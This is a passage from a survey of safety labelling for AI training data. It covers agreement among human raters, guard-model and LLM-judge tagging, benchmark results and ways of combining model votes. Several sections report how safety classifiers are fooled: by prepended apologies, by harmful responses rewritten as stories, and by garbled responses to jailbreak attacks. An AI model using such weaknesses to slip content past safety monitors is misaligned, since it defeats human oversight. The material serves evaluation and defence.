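The type of question also affects how often raters agree. He and colleagues asked the same annotators whether the evidence for a risk was available and whether there was a risk. The annotators agreed on 91.4% of the evidence questions, with a kappa of 0.818, and on 84.8% of the risk questions, with a kappa of 0.746. A policy that asks raters to look for particular things in the text should therefore produce more consistent tags than one that asks how dangerous the text is.

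The effect of training is harder to isolate, because projects with specialist raters often also have detailed manuals and carefully chosen items. The raters of the spoken dialogues received definitions but no labelled examples, yet their alpha was higher than the three safety researchers' kappa. Training may still help on a given set of items, but it can't explain most of the differences in the table. For Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues' human annotators agreed about 74% of the time on ordinary safety data.

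### DICES-350

Most projects use three to five raters per item, which is too few to show whether a split vote on safety reflects a divided public or one careless rater. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by collecting far more labels per item, on far fewer items. DICES-350 contains 350 conversations of up to five turns, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. All 123 raters lived in the United States, and each labelled every conversation.

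The researchers later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 supplied 36,400 overall ratings. Of these raters, 57 were women and 47 were men; 25 were white, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. The researchers had planned to recruit equal numbers from three age groups, but 49 of the 104 were from the youngest, Gen Z.

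Raters saw the whole conversation but judged only the chatbot's last reply. They answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political positions, and breaches of company policy such as promoting a brand. The overall rating was "unsafe" if any answer was "yes", and "unsure" if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure". About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

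This scoring rule probably accounts for some of the disagreement, because it magnifies small mistakes. A rater who wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of the questions, at random, would mark about 28% of safe replies as unsafe. The rule also hides some disagreement, since two raters can mark the same reply as unsafe for unrelated reasons.

The large number of raters makes it possible to estimate how divided people are about a single reply. If opinion is evenly split, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way with 104 raters, about 21 with 22, and more than 40 with five. Even DICES-350 therefore provides little information about how an ethnic group of 22 raters views a single reply, so comparisons between groups have to combine many conversations.

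Comparisons between groups of raters also depend on how agreement is measured. Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did on a standard coefficient of inter-annotator agreement. White raters agreed the most, and multiracial raters the least, when the measure was the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. A group that marks nearly everything safe will have a large majority on most items but may still have a low coefficient, as with any skewed dataset.

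In *A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) argue that disagreements between safety raters may follow their social identities, and that majority voting hides these patterns. Nationality may also matter. For *DiaSafety-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar had three raters from Nigeria and three from India relabel English dialogues that Western raters had already labelled. With so few raters per country, it is difficult to separate national differences from personal ones. A larger companion to DICES-350 has 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations, from raters in India and the United States, although each rater labelled only some of the conversations.

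### Crowds and specialists

Trust and safety specialists, who write a company's rating guidelines and oversee its safety evaluations, also gave every conversation in DICES-350 a reference label. One specialist labelled each conversation and five others checked that label, so it doesn't represent six independent judgements.

The specialists' label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. The specialists chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. Aroyo and colleagues designed the sample so that about half of the conversations would already have an unsafe label. If the specialists labeled exactly half of the conversations unsafe, the crowd's majority would have labeled only 40% of those unsafe, and kappa between the two would be about 0.32.

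Random mistakes would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result. The crowd seems to have had a higher threshold than the specialists for calling something unsafe. One plausible reason is that specialists know the company's rules well and may spot violations that an outsider would miss. Raters may also not have seen breaches of some rules, such as those on politics and brands, as safety problems, because those rules protect the company as much as the user. Majority voting by itself also raises the threshold, since a reply that 45% of raters consider unsafe is labeled safe.

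Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) study the same comparison in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*. They argue that the people who define safety and the people who judge it may reach different conclusions, because views of safety vary with identity, public opinion and the interpretation of laws. On this view, the crowd was not necessarily wrong in all of the 34% of conversations where the labels differed. The specialists' labels are better evidence of whether a reply breaks the company's policy, and the crowd's of how users would see it. Unless a developer decides which of these to measure, the tags on about 119 of the 350 conversations could depend only on whom they ask.

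### Inferring each rater's rules

Oesterling and colleagues tried to explain individual disagreements in DICES-350. Asking raters for their reasons takes time, and people often can't describe accurately how they reached a decision. The researchers instead inferred each rater's rules from the labels, in four steps:

1. They listed concepts that might affect a safety judgement, such as a false claim presented as fact, or a chatbot changing the subject.
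2. A language model marked which concepts were present in each conversation.
3. For each rater, an algorithm searched for a short set of rules that would reproduce that person's labels. Each rule is a combination of concepts, and a conversation that matches any rule counts as unsafe.
4. They compared the rules of different raters, or one rater's rules with rules fitted to the specialists' labels.

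Suppose one rater's rules include "the user raises a harmful topic and the chatbot asks a follow-up question", but the specialists' rules don't. This suggests a specific difference in how the rater and the specialists apply the policy, and the researchers can read the conversations that match the rule.

They first tested the method on language models. When they told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, the inferred rules reflected the difference. Across five models and two datasets, the rules predicted 71% to 83% of labels on new items, so they roughly approximate how a labeller decides.

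The human labels contained examples of all three causes of disagreement. Some raters misunderstood the task and marked conversations unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even though they had to judge only the chatbot's reply, which was fine. The developer can correct these labels without changing the policy.

Other disagreements arose over cases the policy didn't clearly cover. Some raters considered it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject when it should have refused or corrected the user. Others objected when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The specialists had marked both kinds of reply safe. More training would not settle these cases unless the developer added a rule to the manual.

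A third group of disagreements seemed to reflect values. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, raters with a college education objected to what may have been medical advice (tea for a cough), while those with no more than a high school education did not. Cases like these call for deliberation about whose views should count.

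These explanations are best treated as leads to investigate. The analysis uses 43,050 labels, which equals 350 conversations times 123 raters, so it appears to include the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed. Some of the inferred "policies" may therefore describe people clicking through as fast as they could. Each example of differing values rests on one conversation, and with only 350 conversations, an algorithm can easily find a rule that fits a group by chance.

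The method also can't show why raters disagree, only what they disagree about, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers have to interpret the patterns it finds in the labels. A rater who flags every conversation with a harmful user may have misread the instructions, or may believe that a chatbot should never chat politely with such a person. A developer could find out by asking a few of these raters, which would be far cheaper than collecting a reason for every label.

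### One policy or many views

A single policy helps someone who has to filter a dataset, because the filter must either keep or delete each item. Raters also need one to know what is expected of them, and reviewers need one to judge whether a tag is wrong. Split votes are not always worth preserving. If 30% of raters flagged a reply because they were judging the user instead of the reply, recording a "30% unsafe" view would treat their misunderstanding as an opinion about the reply's safety.

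However, majority voting is a poor way to arrive at that single policy. It gives the same label to an item that 51% of raters consider unsafe as to one that all of them do. It also makes value judgments depend on who is recruited. Nearly half of the DICES-350 raters were from Gen Z, and a pool with a different age mix might have produced different majorities. Chance also has a large effect when panels are small. If 40% of potential raters consider an item unsafe, a panel of three will label it unsafe about 35% of the time.

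Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had rules identifying conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority did not. A model trained on the majority's labels would not learn about those objections. The researchers suggest adding each group's distinctive rules to the majority's, so that any group's objection is enough to flag an item. This would protect people whose concerns the majority overlooks. However, the method treats everything as safe until a rule flags it, so a group that finds the majority too strict cannot remove a flag. Adding groups can therefore only increase the number of flagged items, and with it the risk of training a model to refuse reasonable requests.

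Another option is to keep the disagreement in the label. For *ProsocialDialog* (2022), three annotators sorted each chatbot conversation into "casual", "needs caution" or "needs intervention", and wrote a sentence explaining their decision. The final labels have five levels, including "possibly needs caution" and "probably needs caution", to preserve some of the annotators' differences. This takes little extra work and shows users of the data which items are doubtful. But three votes give only a very rough estimate of what a population thinks, and collecting 100 for every item in a large dataset is not feasible.

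Much of the conflict disappears if a project stores every original vote alongside the final tag and the policy version used to assign it. A filter can then use the tag, while the votes show which items need a second look. It makes sense to correct misunderstandings first and then fill gaps in the manual, because only the disagreement that remains is a reasonable guide to differences in values. Aroyo and colleagues note that separating sincere differences from noise needs more research, so the sorting will be imperfect.

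Careful raters with a clear manual will still disagree on some items, and the developer must decide how to handle them. A written rule is better than a vote in these cases. The rule may be just as unpopular with people who disagree, but they can read it, see who is responsible for it and argue for a change. They cannot do this when the outcome depends on which three people labelled the item.

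## How a single expert model tags data and how its tags compare with human ones

In a large dataset, a model usually applies the written rule to each item. It can misapply the rule, as a human rater can, or it can consistently apply a different rule that it learned in training. Both problems can produce the same disagreement with human labels, but they need different remedies.

### From item to tag

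According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the input to a Qwen guard model contains a task description, the safety policy, the harm categories, the conversation and the required output format. For the diary request, the model writes one line with a safety level and another with a category. When it labels a response, it adds a line stating whether the response is a refusal. The developers trained the models on more than 1.19 million examples, so their safety labels probably depend more on those examples than on the policy text.

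A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a set of probabilities, so a developer can read the probability of "unsafe" at the point where the model writes its tag. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) scores guard models this way. If the diary request gets a probability of 0.35, its tag is "safe" with a threshold of 0.5 but "unsafe" with a threshold of 0.3. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but raises more false alarms. A developer who stores the probability can change the threshold later without running the model again.

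The mix of training examples also affects which items a guard model labels unsafe. When the Qwen developers doubled the share of safe examples, their model became more permissive and changed its labels for some borderline items from unsafe to safe.

A developer using a general model puts the policy in the prompt. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), GPT-5-Nano received a policy as its standing instructions and returned its answer in a fixed, machine-readable format, with one field for the rule it gave for the tag. This field makes it easy to sort flagged items by rule and spot any rule that is applied too often, although a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its decision.

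Small choices of wording in the instructions can change how an expert model tags a response. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) studies how ten models answer prompts in 12 South Asian languages, and uses GPT-4o to label each response as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. The instructions define "safe" to include an appropriate refusal, so such a refusal fits two labels. They also count factual errors as unsafe, which, read literally, includes naming the wrong capital of Kerala.

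The same model may also tag the same item differently between runs. GPT-5-Nano always samples its output with some randomness, so *Regime-Conditional Verification* stored one set of tags and reused it. Even with the randomness turned off, some models change their answers. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) repeated the safety judgements of 11 models with this setting. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its answers and GPT-4o 3.1%, while several others changed almost none. Tiny numerical differences between runs can change the answer when two answers are about equally likely, so items whose tags change may be borderline.

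### When the policy changes

In principle, editing a general model's prompt is enough to change the policy it applies. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether the tags change to match the new policy, using 13 models that included GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and three guard models. One of their test sets contained 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Professional annotators had recorded each item's harm category and severity, which together determined the correct tag under any new policy.

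One altered policy defined any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another defined any mention of a harm category as unsafe, including requests for self-harm support resources. On the multilingual set, more than 15% of the tags should have changed, but the models changed only about 5% on average. Accuracy dropped by up to 15 percentage points.

The models also did about as well with no policy text as with the standard policy, so their good results under the standard policy are weak evidence that they were following it. They may have learned similar rules in training.

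The models could follow an unusual rule when it had nothing to do with harm. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most of them tagged everything correctly. However, the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of the items wrong when these were harmful in the ordinary sense but didn't mention sport, and two of the guard models also did poorly on them.

When Alloula and colleagues asked models to apply altered policies using the labels "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", with the same definitions, the models changed more than twice as many tags, though still fewer than they should have. This suggests that the models understood the altered policies but that the word "unsafe" kept the meaning it had in training.

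A developer whose policy departs from common practice should therefore test a model on the items where the two differ. For example, if the policy makes an exception that lets a parent open a missing teenager's diary, a high score on ordinary items would not show whether the model applies that exception. Some models may still follow simple changes well. Alloula and colleagues cite earlier work in which some of four models adapted when a strict definition of safety was replaced with a lenient one.

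Even a change in the prompt's tone can alter a model's tags. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each labelled 110 items under a "conservative" and a "non-conservative" prompt. GPT-5's labels differed between the two prompts on 11 items, and Claude's on four. GPT-5 agreed with the human annotator on 84.5% of items under the conservative prompt and 92.7% under the non-conservative one, so reporting either figure alone would be misleading.

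### Benchmark scores and policy mismatch

A guard model's score on a benchmark depends on its judgement and on how closely its policy matches the one used by the people who labelled the benchmark. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (October 2025) gives results for many guards on the same datasets. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for English items. SafeRLHF contains responses to a wide range of harmful questions, and XSTest is built around harmless requests that sound dangerous.

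| Guard model | Aegis prompts | OpenAI moderation prompts | SafeRLHF responses | XSTest responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 71.5 | 79.5 | 45.2 | 89.8 |
| WildGuard | 89.4 | 72.1 | 64.2 | 94.7 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 70.3 | 82.1 | 44.2 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 91.4 | 68.8 | 70.5 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 76.0 | 81.3 | 64.2 | 93.7 |

Llama Guard 3 scores 89.8 on one set of responses and 45.2 on another. A difference between the guard's policy and the benchmark's could produce a gap this large, even if the guard applied its own policy perfectly. Suppose a benchmark labels 500 responses unsafe, and a guard's policy covers 150 of those and no others. The guard would then have a precision of 100% and a recall of 30%, for an F1 of 46.

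A reversal in ranking between benchmarks is better evidence than a low score that a model's safety standard differs from a benchmark's. WildGuard scores 19 points higher than ShieldGemma on the Aegis prompts but 10 points lower on OpenAI's. If ShieldGemma were simply a worse classifier, it should score lower on both. Qwen3Guard's strict and loose settings, which differ only in how they treat controversial items, also reverse their ranking between these two benchmarks.

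These reversals are more common for prompts than for responses. The Qwen developers suggest that some benchmarks label borderline prompts as safe on the assumption that the model will answer them safely, while others label them as unsafe to stop the risk before the model responds.

The report gives the largest Qwen guard an average of 90.0 on English prompts, using whichever setting scored higher on each benchmark. With either setting fixed throughout, the average would be about 86, just below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing model. Without a clear policy to guide the choice, someone with unlabelled data can't count on picking the better setting each time. The choice matters much less for responses, where the average is 83.6 in strict mode and 83.9 with the better setting.

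The clearest case of mismatch is a Chinese dataset on politically sensitive topics, made by the Qwen developers, who labelled 862 of its 1,412 prompts harmful. Qwen3Guard scores 88.6 on it in strict mode, and Llama Guard 3 scores 19.8. Marking every prompt unsafe would score 76. To score as low as it did, Llama Guard 3 must have marked nearly nine in ten of the harmful prompts as safe. It scores 46.6 and 70.3 on two other sets of Chinese prompts, so language is not the main reason. Political misinformation is one of Qwen3Guard's harm categories, and a guard without an equivalent category would be unlikely to flag these prompts.

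Llama Guard 3's low score of 45.2 could reflect a narrow policy, poor judgement or both. A developer can tell which by sorting the missed items by category. Misses that cluster in categories outside the guard's policy indicate a mismatch, while misses spread over categories it covers indicate poor judgement. There is some evidence that the SafeRLHF labels follow a rule that models can apply. With the collection's policy in its prompt, GPT-5-Nano agreed with the human labels on 91.9% of 16,422 SafeRLHF items, with a kappa of 0.838. GPT-5-Nano is a different kind of model from the guards, so the policy may not account for all of its improvement over them.

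The benchmark's labels can also be wrong or debatable. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts on which a strong guard had disagreed with the existing label. Their kappa with one another was only 0.55 on a safe/unsafe scale, so people also disagreed about many of the guard's supposed errors. Replacing the original labels with the new ones raised the average F1 on held-out data slightly, from 0.800 to 0.811.

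### Comparisons with human raters

In an early comparison, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) asked GPT-4 to analyse each of the 350 conversations in DICES-350 and rate it from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (definitely unsafe). Their paper, *Annotation alignment*, compared these ratings with the share of 112 raters who had marked each conversation unsafe. The correlation was 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they converted GPT-4's ratings to safe or unsafe, the labels the raters had used, the correlation was 0.59, higher than for about 81% of individual raters.

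Small differences in correlation become large differences in that ranking. GPT-3.5's best correlation on the same safe/unsafe scale was 0.48, which put it at the 34th percentile, and GPT-4o's 0.51 put it at the 52nd. A model can also correlate highly with human ratings and still flag far too many items or too few. GPT-4 is long out of date, but few later studies have so many raters per item.

The disagreements were systematic, with GPT-4 more lenient than most raters about advice and stricter about prejudice. It rated 27 conversations as safe that most raters considered unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on subjects such as health, law or relationships. It rated 21 as unsafe that most raters considered safe. In 15 of those, the chatbot had made a biased remark that raters didn't find harmful, or had failed to condemn one by the user. Movva and colleagues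 note that a revised prompt might bring GPT-4 closer to the raters.

The *IndicSafe* comparison is much larger, but fewer people judged each item. Eighteen bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 of the study's 60,000 responses, spread across languages, models and harm categories, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. GPT-4o's kappa with those labels was 0.64. The annotators' kappa with one another was 0.67 on a subset that more than one person labelled.

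A separate review of 400 items found 33 unsafe responses that GPT-4o had labelled safe and 15 harmless ones it had labelled unsafe. GPT-4o marked 18.7% of all responses unsafe. If that rate also held for the 400, it missed more than a third of the unsafe ones. The instructions may partly explain this, because Pattnayak and Chowdhuri told the annotators to choose "unsafe" when a response felt 60% likely to be so, but GPT-4o's prompt contained no such advice.

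*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied a related task, judging responses to requests that combine an image with text. GPT-4o answered nine questions about each response, and 35 annotators labelled 20 samples each, with their majority vote used as the reference. GPT-4o matched the majority 92.22% of the time on whether a response contained harmful content, with a kappa of 0.72. Kappa was 0.87 on whether a response contained a refusal, which is easier to see in the text.

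The percentages Shi and colleagues report all correspond to whole numbers out of 180, so the sample probably had 180 items. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.72 is roughly 0.58 to 0.86. They conclude that GPT-4o's judgement is comparable to that of human experts, but they don't report how well the annotators agreed with one another, so the data can't support that comparison.

Two studies of newer models report a human figure for comparison. In *ScopeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged whether 200 responses about cultural norms were appropriate, evasive or harmful. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro judged which kinds of national-security harm were present.

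| Study | Model | Kappa, model and human reference | Kappa between humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| *ScopeBench* | GPT-5.5 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| *ROK-FORTRESS* | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The two figures in each row are close, but the comparison is biased in the model's favour. The model is scored against a consensus or adjudicated label, which should contain fewer errors than one person's label, while the human figure measures agreement between individual raters. A careful rater from outside the panel might well have a higher kappa with the consensus than the one in the human column.

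The choice of rater can matter more than the choice of model. Mishra and colleagues had two people and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite label the same 1,050 prompt-response pairs. The first person marked 161 as harmful, the second 103 and the model 163. Gemini's labels matched the first person's more closely than the second person's did. Compared with the second person alone, the model would have seemed much too strict.

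Newer models do not always agree more closely with human raters. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* gave four models the same instructions and the same 200 responses, 112 of which people had labelled unsafe. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human labels on 93% of the responses, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 91%, the older guard model Llama Guard 2 on 84.5%, and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest of the four, on 82%. Sonnet 5 may have applied a different standard rather than judged badly, but a developer who wanted those raters' labels would still have done better with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

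### Disagreement between pairs of models

Replacing one model with another changes a dataset's labels because models differ in their standards. Oesterling and colleagues had five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three from Alibaba's Qwen family) label responses about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a widely used set of prompts and responses with safe/unsafe labels. Every pair of models, including those from the same family, disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items. BeaverTails has no detailed labelling guidelines, so each model probably applied its own standard of safety.

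Oesterling and colleagues suggest that 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels could change if different people relabelled the data. This is a guess because they apply a rate for models on one subject to human raters on every subject.

Clearer instructions, or just different ones, can make models agree more often. In the surveillance study, GPT-5 and Claude disagreed on 14 of the 110 items under the conservative prompt and on five under the other. Agreement also varies by subject. *Latent Safety Probes* compared Llama Guard 3 with two general models on 200 items per scenario, and the average kappa between pairs ranged from 0.436 to 0.835 across scenarios. The lowest figure may be largely due to the low base rate of unsafe items. One set of labels used to check that scenario was only 1% unsafe, with six disputed items.

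### Apologies, stories and unfamiliar text

Some errors come from features of the text unrelated to harm. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant paired each response with a copy that began with an apology, then asked 11 models which of the two was safer. The right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo had a net preference of 97 for the apologetic copy, where 100 means choosing it every time. One model, Command R, had a net preference of 49 for the original response.

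This is probably because chatbots usually apologise when they refuse, so in most data an apology is a good sign that a response is safe. The apology is misleading when the response then complies. One of the study's examples opens with a refusal and then supplies the requested tweets about chemtrails.

The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, in which each pair came from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's responses changed how often it won by up to 15 percentage points, while changing which response came first shifted results by up to 29 points. Response order can't affect a tag on a single item, but an apology could. The 11 models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be less easily misled.

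Measuring agreement with people would not have revealed the models' sensitivity to irrelevant features, such as apologies. The models agreed with the majority of three annotators on 62% to 71% of 2,303 pairs, but those with higher agreement were not reliably more resistant to these features. If most safe responses in a validation set contain an apology, a model that relies only on apologies will score well on it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant recommend testing both agreement and resistance. A developer can easily test resistance by adding an apology to responses already known to be harmful and counting how many tags change.

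Style has a similar effect on guard models. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses in different styles, which had almost no effect on human judgements. When the responses were rewritten as stories, the share of harmful ones that went undetected rose by 24 percentage points for one classifier, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. Llama Guard instead raised slightly more false alarms. Bullet points made every guard a little more accurate.

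*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looks at larger changes. Its data include often garbled responses to attacks designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and responses from models other than the one used to validate the labeller. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, performance often fell close to chance. Adjusting the threshold didn't fix this, because it only makes a labeller stricter or more lenient, which doesn't help when the scores no longer separate harmful from harmless text. Instruction data that include attack prompts therefore need their own validation sample.

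### Languages, groups and specialist subjects

Guards trained mainly on English can fail badly in other languages. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, WildGuard scores 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic on a multilingual set of toxic prompts. In strict mode, the largest Qwen guard, trained on many languages, scores 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic. It averages 83.9 over 30 less common languages, compared with 37.5 for WildGuard. Guard models can therefore work well in many languages, but a guard's English score is a poor guide to how well it will do in others.

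In the *IndicSafe* study, GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators differed less between languages, with kappa ranging from 0.69 for Hindi to 0.57 for Nepali. Each figure is based on about 250 items and has a margin of error of roughly 0.08, so some of the gap between the best and worst of the 12 languages could be due to chance. Kappa varied more by subject, from 0.71 for harmful instructions to 0.56 for prompts designed to be ambiguous.

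Slang and new expressions also make labeling harder within a single language. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 English prompts whose safety depended on terms or events from after July 2024. Explaining the term in the prompt raised the models' F1 by 0.06 on average, and an irrelevant explanation did little harm. Explanations did not consistently help with the multilingual prompts, probably because the models already knew most of the regional terms. A short glossary is therefore worth adding when the vocabulary is likely to be newer than the model.

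Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, had 17 models label 5,000 Bangla comments for hate speech, using six labels from "violence" to "not hateful". They told each model to act as an annotator with a particular identity, such as female or male, and counted how often its label changed when only the identity changed. The labels changed often, and they also depended strongly on how detailed the instructions were. Larger models were not consistently better. GPT-4o-mini's F1 was 42.4% when the stated identity was "politician".

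Hasan and colleagues treat any such change as bias because they think a good annotator's label should not depend on who the annotator is. But human raters' labels do sometimes vary with their background, so a model might be imitating a real difference. There is little good evidence that models can do this accurately. When Movva and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two racial groups had rated a DICES-350 conversation as more unsafe, its answers were almost unrelated to the real differences. Labels from a model given an identity therefore can't replace labels from members of that group.

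It is harder to tell whether a model's ordinary tags favour one group's views. Movva and colleagues found no significant difference in GPT-4's agreement with ten groups defined by race and gender, but the groups were too small to rule out a difference. Raters' agreement with GPT-4 varied about as much within a group as across all raters.

Specialist subjects are hard for both people and models to tag. In the national-security study, Gemini 3 Pro's kappa with the human consensus was 0.68 for whether a response helped someone exploit a vulnerability, but only 0.50 for how specific the response was. Specificity matters because many policies allow general information but forbid usable instructions. Gemini also matched at least one of the human annotators in 81.9% of cases, but that is a lenient test when the annotators often disagree. For the model's score to be informative, a developer in such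 a field needs a more detailed rule about what counts as specific and people with enough expertise to apply it.

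## Combining the labels of several models

A developer who doesn't trust one model's labels can combine labels from several models. Ideally, when one model makes a mistake, the others outvote it. How often that happens depends on the rule for combining the labels and on what the developer does with items the models disagree on.

### Voting rules

Suppose a user writes, "My grandmother died and left a locked diary. How can I open it without breaking it?" The rule against reading other people's private papers without consent doesn't mention the dead. Models A and B tag the request as unsafe, while C, D and E tag it as safe.

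Under a simple majority, the request is labeled safe by three votes to two. If one unsafe vote is enough to flag an item, the request is labeled unsafe. If flagging requires all five votes, it is labeled safe. A supermajority rule might keep an item only when at least four of the five models agree, so the developer would discard this request. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy could produce either label. A graded label avoids choosing between safe and unsafe by recording "two of five unsafe", or a level such as "disputed, leaning safe".

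The table shows the errors that the counting rules would produce if each model caught 80% of unsafe items, wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones, and made its mistakes independently of the others.

| Rule | Diary request | Unsafe items tagged safe | Safe items tagged unsafe | Items discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | depends on the model | 20% | 5% | none |
| Simple majority | safe | 5.8% | 0.1% | none |
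| Any unsafe vote | unsafe | 0.03% | 22.6% | none |
| All five must vote unsafe | safe | 67.2% | under 0.01% | none |
| Four of five, rest discarded | discarded | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 25.6% of unsafe, 2.3% of safe |

Flagging an item when any model votes unsafe misses almost no unsafe items but produces many false alarms. This rule may suit a developer who only deletes flagged items and has plenty of data. Requiring all five models to vote unsafe has the opposite effect, and suits a developer who pairs flagged prompts with refusals and wants to avoid teaching a model to refuse harmless requests. The majority rule reduces both errors here, but real models often make the same mistakes, so a real panel gains less than the table suggests.

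The four-of-five rule makes few errors because it discards difficult items. In this example it discards unsafe items 11 times as often as safe ones, because the models are less reliable on unsafe items. A graded label discards no items, and a developer who stores the vote count can apply any of the counting rules later. But anyone who has to keep or delete an item must still choose a threshold.

A voting rule also has to cover missing votes. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a study of a method for making fine-tuned models safer, three models voted on whether responses were safe. If one gave no valid answer and the other two disagreed, the larger of the two decided the label. Such ties were very rare. Using a single judge instead of the majority vote mattered much more, because it could erase or reverse the method's measured benefit on some of the smaller models tested.

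### Weighting models by accuracy

A simple majority gives a poor model as much influence as a good one. With enough human labels, a developer can measure each model's accuracy and weight its votes accordingly. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates without knowing the correct answers. Their paper concerned patient records, but the method works for any set of labels:

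1. Give every item a provisional tag, such as the majority's.
2. Treat these tags as correct and calculate each model's error rates, counting missed unsafe items and false alarms separately.
3. Use the error rates, and the estimated share of unsafe items, to calculate the probability that each item is unsafe.
4. Recalculate the error rates from those probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

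Suppose the method estimates that 10% of requests are unsafe. Models A and B catch 90% of these and wrongly flag 5% of safe requests, while C, D and E catch 60% and wrongly flag 10%. Before any votes, the odds that the diary request is unsafe are 0.1 to 0.9. An unsafe vote from A or B multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.05 = 18, and a safe vote from C, D or E multiplies them by 0.40/0.90 ≈ 0.44:

odds = (0.1/0.9) × 18² × (0.40/0.90)³ ≈ 3.16

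probability = 3.16 / (1 + 3.16) ≈ 76%

The weighted tag is therefore "unsafe", although most of the models voted "safe". If only 1% of requests were unsafe, the same five votes would give a 22% probability that the request is unsafe, and the tag would be "safe".

This calculation assumes that, for a given correct tag, the models make mistakes independently of each other. If A and B always voted alike, B's vote would add no information, and the probability for the diary request would be 15% instead of 76%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proposes an alternative for panels where this assumption is false.

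The method also needs at least three models to work from votes alone. With safe/unsafe tags, two models' votes produce four combinations, whose shares provide only three independent numbers. The method has to estimate five: the share of unsafe items and two error rates for each model. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which classified code comments rather than safety, used the method with two models but took its starting values from 400 human labels.

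Even with many models, the method can treat a shared error as correct. If four models overlook an exception in the policy and the fifth applies it correctly, the method will rate the fifth as unreliable and give it less weight. *AGORA* (2026), which presents another way to weight model judges, warns that weights learned only from the judges inherit any bias the judges all share. It also found that the Dawid-Skene method needs several times as many items as its own method to reach the same accuracy.

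Human labels can expose a bias that the models share. A developer could use a small set of human labels to find and drop the weakest models, or to estimate how likely an item is to be unsafe given the whole panel's votes. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that the second approach usually makes better use of a fixed number of labels. A model with mediocre accuracy can still be informative if its errors are predictable.

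A system can also use weights to choose one model's label instead of taking a vote. *Aegis* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of Aegis 2.0, did this with three guard models that started with equal weights. For each item, it picked one model at random, with higher-weighted models more likely to be chosen, and used that model's label. After feedback on the item, it reduced the weights of the models that had been wrong. At one of the settings tested, a mistake with a loss of 1 cut a model's weight by about 5%, so a model with 20 more such mistakes than another would have about 37% of the other's weight.

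Two of the guards were versions of Llama Guard, one trained to treat items marked "Needs Caution" as unsafe (the defensive version) and the other to treat them as safe (the permissive version). The defensive version had the higher F1 on the Aegis test set (0.85 against 0.76), but the permissive version did better on OpenAI's moderation data (0.77 against 0.68). Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes showed the same pattern. In the weighting experiment, GPT-4 supplied the feedback, so the weights reflected agreement with GPT-4. The system also used only one guard's tag per item, so the other guards' tags couldn't correct a mistake.

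### What developers do with disputed items

Three large safety datasets handle disagreement within a panel differently. One gives disputed items their own tag, another discards them, and the third grades them.

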